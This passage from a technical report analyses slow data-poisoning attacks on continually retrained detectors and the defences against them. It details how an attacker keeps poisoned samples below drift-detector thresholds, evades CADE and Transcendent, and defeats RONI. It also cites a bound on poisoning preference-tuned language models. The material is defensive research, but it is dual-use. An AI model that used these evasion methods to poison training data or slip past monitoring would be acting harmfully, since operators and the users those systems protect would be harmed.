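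One test did include an attacker who knows the measure and keeps the discrepancy of his images low. The lower he kept it, the less accuracy the model lost in the final batch, with the loss shrinking from 30 points to 5. But the results table lists the model as having ordinary training, so the test apparently shows how much hiding weakens the attack but not whether the full defence would have stopped it.

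The main attacks lasted only one to nine batches before the final one. Zhu and colleagues used the discrepancy to guide gradient clipping in a longer test, which simulated federated learning with 500 poisoned updates. Accuracy ended at 79.8%, compared with 79.0% for ordinary clipping and 69.2% without a defence.

An old model should still be a useful baseline against a slow attack, since the first version of the hypothetical detector would flag the inputs that the attacker sends after 100 rounds. But it would also flag a new backup program that the current version has correctly learned to accept. Because the discrepancy between old and current models grows over time even on clean samples, Zhu and colleagues raise the detection threshold with every batch. On CIFAR-10 it starts at 0.5 and increases by 0.02 per batch, so after 100 batches it would be 2.5. An attacker could stay below the threshold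 if the discrepancy on the poisoned samples grew no faster than the threshold did.

### Attacking the drift detector itself

Malware analysts use drift detectors to decide which files to inspect. Because analysts can examine only a fixed number, the detector ranks new files by how unusual they are and passes on the top ones. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied an attacker who must get the classifier to label his malware harmless and also keep the drift detector from ranking it among the files for inspection.

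The attacks targeted two detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE uses an autoencoder to place files of the same class close together in a compressed space, and it treats a file as unusual if it lies at an atypical distance from every class centre. Transcendent compares a new file with known files of each class, in these tests by measuring how far files lie from a linear boundary between harmless software and malware.

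The attacker knows 10% of the training data and uses surrogate models to design his changes. He adds a trigger to harmless programs and submits them with their correct labels. Once the classifier is retrained, he adds the same trigger to malware. For Windows files, he can change only 17 of 2,381 features without breaking the program, and he can only increase their values.

Against the classifier alone, the attack succeeded between 87% and 100% of the time with as few as 100 poisoned Windows files, depending on the surrogate, and adding more files never reduced that rate. When the attacker also had to get past a drift detector with an autoencoder, adding more files sometimes reduced overall success.

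This probably happens because the autoencoder runs out of space near the centre of the harmless class. It must reconstruct every training file, so it has to keep different files apart in the compressed space. As poisoned programs crowd the area near the centre, it moves files with the trigger further out, and malware with the trigger then looks unusual. The table shows the average distance from the harmless centre in four set-ups for CADE. Distances are comparable only within a row.

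| Files | CADE's compressed space | Attacker's surrogate | Least poison | Most poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 8 dimensions | Small autoencoder | 1.15 (100 files) | 2.33 (1,000 files) |
| Windows | 128 dimensions | Large autoencoder | 0.229 (100 files) | 0.148 (1,000 files) |
| Android | 8 dimensions | Ordinary classifier | 1.03 (500 files) | 0.87 (4,000 files) |
| Android | 128 dimensions | Small autoencoder | 1.72 (500 files) | 2.39 (4,000 files) |

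The effect therefore isn't universal. In the second and third rows, more poison moved the files closer to the harmless centre. Attacks using surrogate autoencoders target that centre directly, which can make the crowding worse. Evasion, where the attacker changes only the malware, had a similar result. Larger changes fooled the classifier more often but could make the files more anomalous under CADE. Transcendent sometimes accepted these files because it treats a file far on the harmless side of its boundary as typical of harmless files.

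Yang and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate, but the operator's workload is fixed. In most tests, analysts inspected 500 files, which was 8% of the Windows files and 12% of the Android files in the month they examined. The attacker deliberately targeted the drift detector but had to use surrogates.

The attacker also has to contend with how the operator chooses training data. Only the most unusual new files enter the next training set, so his poisoned programs have to look unusual enough to be selected, while his later malware has to look ordinary. The experiments retrained the models only once, and all the new training files came from the attacker. If a slow attacker added 20 files in each of 50 rounds and the operator kept them all, the autoencoder would eventually have to fit the same 1,000 files, so crowding might limit him too. If the operator dropped old files, the number in training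 at any one time would stay small, and the attacker might avoid crowding.

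## Can the update process itself limit the drift?

An operator who can't tell poisoned samples from clean ones can still limit how far any set of samples moves the model. Some limits are part of the training rule, such as a maximum step size or a penalty for moving away from a trusted model. Others concern who may contribute data, which tests a new version must pass before release, and how the operator goes back to an earlier version.

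### Limits on a single step

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than $c$ to length $c$, so with learning rate $\eta$, one update moves the weights by at most $\eta c$. Over $T$ updates the limit is $\eta c\,T$, which keeps growing as updates continue. A small learning rate has the same weakness. Clipping did well against the attack by Pang and colleagues because that attack does most of its damage in one final update. A slow attacker's gradients may be shorter than $c$, in which case clipping doesn't change them.

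Clipping each sample's gradient separately is more useful, because it weakens samples at the edge. In the invented detector, a poisoned sample pulls the centre $m$ from a distance of 3, while most clean samples lie within 1. If the operator cuts every pull to a length of at most 1, the poison loses two thirds of its strength. Where clean data pull back, the centre then stops near 0.08 instead of 0.16. Where they don't, it moves by 0.005 a round instead of 0.015, so the attacker needs 300 rounds to do what took him 100. (The figures for the invented detector here and below are original calculations.)

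Clipping also slows learning from a new kind of normal traffic far from the old centre. NIST discusses clipping together with differential privacy, which adds noise to training so that no single record can change the model much. It concludes that both methods may partly protect federated learning from attackers who tamper with model updates, but that they usually lower accuracy and don't stop the attacks completely.

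### A penalty for leaving a trusted model

To limit the sum of all steps, the operator can penalise distance from a trusted model. For a single weight $w$ with trusted value $w_0$, training then minimises

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}(w-w_0)^2$$

The penalty adds $\lambda(w-w_0)$ to the gradient. If $d_t = w_t - w_0$ and the data contribute a gradient $g_t$, one update gives

$$d_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,d_t - \eta\, g_t$$

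Suppose that no data gradient is larger than $G$ and that $\eta\lambda$ is at most 1. Starting from the trusted model, the weight can be at most $\eta G$ away after one update and $\eta G\,[1+(1-\eta\lambda)]$ after two. Continuing in this way produces a geometric series:

$$|d_T| \le \eta G\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta\lambda)^k = \frac{G}{\lambda}\left[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T\right] \le \frac{G}{\lambda}$$

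The weight never moves further than $G/\lambda$, even if the attacker controls every sample. If the attacker controls a share $p$ of the samples and the clean samples have no effect on this weight, it moves at most $pG/\lambda$ on average.

The penalty resists genuine changes too. Suppose that a real change in the traffic moves the best value of the weight by $\delta$, that the clean loss has curvature $h$, and that the poison pushes with an average strength of $pq$. The forces balance at

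$$d_\infty = \frac{h\,\delta + p\,q}{h+\lambda}$$

Without the penalty, the denominator would be $h$, so the penalty shrinks the real adaptation and the malicious shift by the same factor. The table uses $\lambda = 0.1$ and the invented detector's push of $pq = 0.15$.

| Curvature of the clean loss | Shift from poison, no penalty | Shift from poison, with penalty | Share of a real change learned |
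|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 15 | 1.4 | 9% |
| 0 | No limit | 1.5 | None |

The penalty helps most in directions where clean data have little effect, such as the weight for the unused network protocol. If technicians later start using that protocol for legitimate reasons, the detector will be slow to accept it and may never fully accept it.

The cap also requires the trusted model to stay fixed. If the operator penalises distance from last week's version and trains until the weights settle, an attacker can shift the weights by up to $pG/\lambda$ every week in a direction where the loss is flat. The penalties that Hu and Duan analyse also use a moving reference model. CoTTA and ROID, which withstood most attacks on test-time adaptation, keep returning to the original weights instead.

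### A guarantee against an attacker who adapts

In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) computed limits, which they call certificates, on the damage from an attacker who watches the model learn and adjusts the poison. Earlier certificates covered attackers who poison a dataset once, before training.

In their set-up, the learner updates on one sample at a time. Each sample is poisoned with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise drawn from a fixed clean distribution. The attacker sees the model's whole history and can choose any poisoned sample from a permitted set, such as inputs of length at most 1. The attacker wants to maximize the long-run average of some loss $\ell$.

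The certificate uses a function $V$ that assigns a number to each possible setting of the weights. If $\theta$ are the current weights, $z$ is the attacker's sample and $\theta'$ are the weights after the next update, then

$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \max_{\theta,\,z}\;\Big\{\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(\theta')\big] - V(\theta)\Big\}$$

If $V$ stays within fixed limits, its average change approaches zero over a long run. Adding that change to the loss therefore leaves the long-run average loss the same, so this average can't exceed the largest value of the loss plus the change in $V$.

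A learner that estimates a single average shows how this works. Let the true average be 0, let the update be $\theta' = (1-\eta)\theta + \eta z$, and let the attacker send values up to 3. Take the error $\theta$ as the loss and try $V(\theta) = c\,\theta$. The expression in braces becomes

$$(1-c\,\eta)\,\theta + c\,\eta\,\varepsilon z$$

With $c = 1/\eta$ the first term disappears, and the maximum is $3\varepsilon$, or 0.15 at a poison share of 5%. No strategy can produce a larger average error. A poor choice of $V$ gives a bound that is still true but less useful. With half that $c$, it would be 1.575 if errors up to 3 were possible. (This example is also an original calculation.)

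Bose and colleagues let $V$ be any quadratic function and use convex optimisation to find the one with the lowest bound. They then use the certificate to choose the learner's settings, such as its learning rate, by minimising

$$\text{loss without an attack} + \kappa \times \text{certificate}$$

A larger $\kappa$ gives more protection but worsens ordinary performance. The operator doesn't know future data, so the method averages this sum over related datasets.

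#### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, Bose and colleagues estimated averages in 20 dimensions. Their defence added random noise to each update, using the certificate to set the amount in each direction. They tuned the defence on 10 random distributions, tested it on 50 others, and reported much better results than without a defence.

That result is puzzling, because noise can't lower the worst case in this task. An attacker who sees the full history could calculate how much of the current estimate is due to noise and send the samples he would have sent without it. The squared error would then be the old one plus the variance of the noise. Perhaps the simulated attacker wasn't the strongest possible. (This objection follows from the update rule and isn't in the paper.)

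The other experiments used linear classifiers with a hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. A pretrained network turned each picture into features, which the researchers reduced to 30. In one experiment, they tuned the learning rate and the penalty on pairs of handwritten digits such as 4 and 9, then tested the classifier on 1 and 7. They also used pictures of clothing, small photographs, and a model that scores chatbot answers for helpfulness and correctness. In the picture experiments, the poison share ranged from 1% to 5%.

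Two of the three attacks computed their samples from the current weights, and the third flipped labels. None did more damage than the certificate allowed. Badly chosen settings produced both high certificates and more successful attacks.

Bose and colleagues plot the damage from the best attack they tried and their certified upper bound on damage. The strongest possible attack lies between the two, but they don't put a number on the gap. Some of the gap comes from the method, which allows only quadratic functions for $V$. The method also treats whether a clean sample has zero loss as a value anywhere from 0 to 1 instead of a yes or no, so the bound covers situations that can't occur.

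The proof also uses the fact that the penalty keeps the weight vector no longer than $1/\lambda$, which is the cap derived above with the trusted model at zero and $G=1$. For the penalties tested, from 0.003 to 0.06, the cap ranges from about 333 down to 17. That is a weak limit when the inputs have length at most 1 and a score of 1 already counts as safely correct.

*Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* suggests uses in fraud detection and in training large AI systems on feedback, but it demonstrates its method only on averages and linear models and leaves neural networks to future work. It also assumes that the clean data doesn't change, which is a serious limitation for an intrusion detector. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) also certifies gradient-based training, against an attacker who knows the data, the model's design and the training settings. It suggests combining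 such proofs with defences that aggregate several models.

### Testing each sample's effect

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed measuring what each email does to the filter before training on it. Their method, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), has three steps:

1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from the initial pool.
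2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the candidate, and compare their errors on the test emails.
3. Repeat this five times, average the differences, and reject the candidate if it does significant harm.

They tried it on 120 ordinary spam emails and on seven versions of a dictionary attack, which fills spam with words that also occur in legitimate mail. With one attack email added, the filter correctly classified at least 6.8 fewer legitimate emails on average. An ordinary spam email reduced the number by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every attack email and rejected no ordinary spam.

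RONI failed against focused attacks, which aim to block one particular future email. For example, a company might send spam containing a competitor's name and products so that the filter blocks the competitor's bid. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in each target email changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. RONI may detect no harm because its test emails need not resemble the target.

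Slow poison can also pass because each sample has so little effect. In the first round, all the poison together raises the invented detector's share of missed attacks from 2.28% to 2.36%, or one extra miss in about 1,200 attacks. RONI magnifies the effect by using a small training set, but not enough to expose the poison. If the detector averaged 20 clean samples, adding one poisoned sample at the edge would cause about 0.2 extra misses among 25 test attacks. The same sample would also reduce false alarms, so the detector might appear to improve on a test set of mostly normal traffic.

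The method also requires a lot of computation. With 100,000 new samples a week and five repetitions, the company would have to train half a million extra models. According to NIST, later methods need less computation.

### Testing each version on fixed data

The operator can test the updated model instead of its training samples. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, calls for verification and validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. To detect a slow attack, these tests need a reference set of trusted data that is never used in updates.

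The choice of test samples matters a lot. After 20 rounds without any pull from clean data, the invented detector's boundary has moved from 3 to 3.3. On a test set with 1% attacks, its overall accuracy has risen by 0.06 percentage points because the drop in false alarms outweighs the extra missed attacks. But it misses half of the attacks between 3 and 3.5, which the original detector only just caught. The operator should therefore report separate results for each class and for samples near the boundary. The test set should also include rare traffic that an attacker might exploit, such as connections over the unused protocol.

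Each version also has to meet a fixed standard. In this example, misses in the band near the edge rise by about 2 to 4 points a round, so a rule that allows each version to be up to 5 points worse than the last would never stop the attack.

However, a reference set becomes outdated. If intruders take over a remote-access tool that used to be safe, a detector that correctly learns to flag it will fail the old tests. Analysts then have to label new reference samples by hand, because labels supplied by the current detector would shift with its decision boundary.

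### Limits on sources and delays

Limiting how many samples each source may contribute lowers the poison share $p$ and every cap proportional to it. If the company trains on 100,000 samples a week and takes at most 100 from each source, an attacker needs 10 sources to supply 1% of the data and 50 to supply 5%. The limit works well where new identities are hard to obtain, but less well where anyone can open another account. It also slows useful learning when one new backup server produces most of the unfamiliar traffic.

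Attackers can also try to make one message look like many. NIST describes how someone submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service for sharing and checking suspicious files, to make it misclassify the family. NSA recommends looking for near-duplicates, though mainly to prevent overfitting. For data collected from the web, it also suggests requiring agreement between sources, for example by trusting an image's caption only if the two appear together on many websites.

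*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) gives a mathematical limit on poisoning for a method that adjusts language models using people's preferences. To significantly affect the final model, an attacker must control a number of preferences per round that grows with the square root of the number of users. With 100 times as many users, the attacker would need ten times as many preferences, which is a tenth as large a share of the total.

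Operators can also delay the use of new data. For collections such as Wikipedia's, NSA suggests freezing edits long enough for people to review them before a copy is released, so that an attacker has to keep control of the data for longer. The company could hold each week's traffic for a month and correct the labels of any thefts that analysts discover in that time. If they discover none, the delay only postpones the shift, and NSA warns that subtle changes can look valid to human reviewers. The detector would also learn about every new kind of intrusion a month later.

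### Returning to an earlier version

Saved versions let the operator undo a shift, but only if they go back far enough. Suppose the company discovers the attack on the invented detector in round 100, again without any pull, and has kept the last eight versions. The oldest misses 27% of attacks, hardly better than the current version's 31%. Also keeping a few much older versions would take little storage.

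The operator also has to remove the attacker's samples from any replay buffer or training archive, and any wrong labels the biased detector gave to other people's traffic. The NSA recommends keeping a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it was changed. For a self-labelling detector, this record should also include the model version that supplied each label.

Investigators may not know which samples to look for. NIST describes poison forensics, which traces an attack discovered while the model is in use back to the training samples responsible. This may be harder with slow poisoning, because thousands of samples could each have contributed a little. An operator who can't identify the poisoned samples could discard every update since the last trusted version, but the detector would also lose whatever it had correctly learned in that time.

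The NSA also recommends adding clean training data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples. This could help where clean data pull the boundary back, but it did little against backdoors in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

### Who decides whether a change is real?

NSA tells operators to distinguish attacks from drift partly by speed, because it considers gradual changes more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones more likely to be attacks. This may be true on average, since drift is common, but an operator who dismissed every gradual change as drift would miss slow poisoning. Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification has a similar weakness.

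The operator could limit how far the model may move before people examine it, rather than block all slow change. Suppose the invented detector may move its centre up to 0.3 from the last version analysts approved. Ignoring random disturbances, a slow attack that moves it by 0.015 a round triggers a review after 20 rounds, by which time the detector misses 4.5% of attacks. Halving the allowance to 0.15 would limit missed attacks to 3.2% but double the number of reviews.

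Real changes use up the allowance too. If the company's own traffic moves the centre by 0.1 a round, analysts have to review the detector every three rounds or let it become outdated. To tell real changes from poisoning, they also need evidence from outside the model, such as hand-labelled connections or confirmation from the team that installed the new software. If they mistake poisoning for a real change and approve the new version, the attacker can move the centre by another 0.3.
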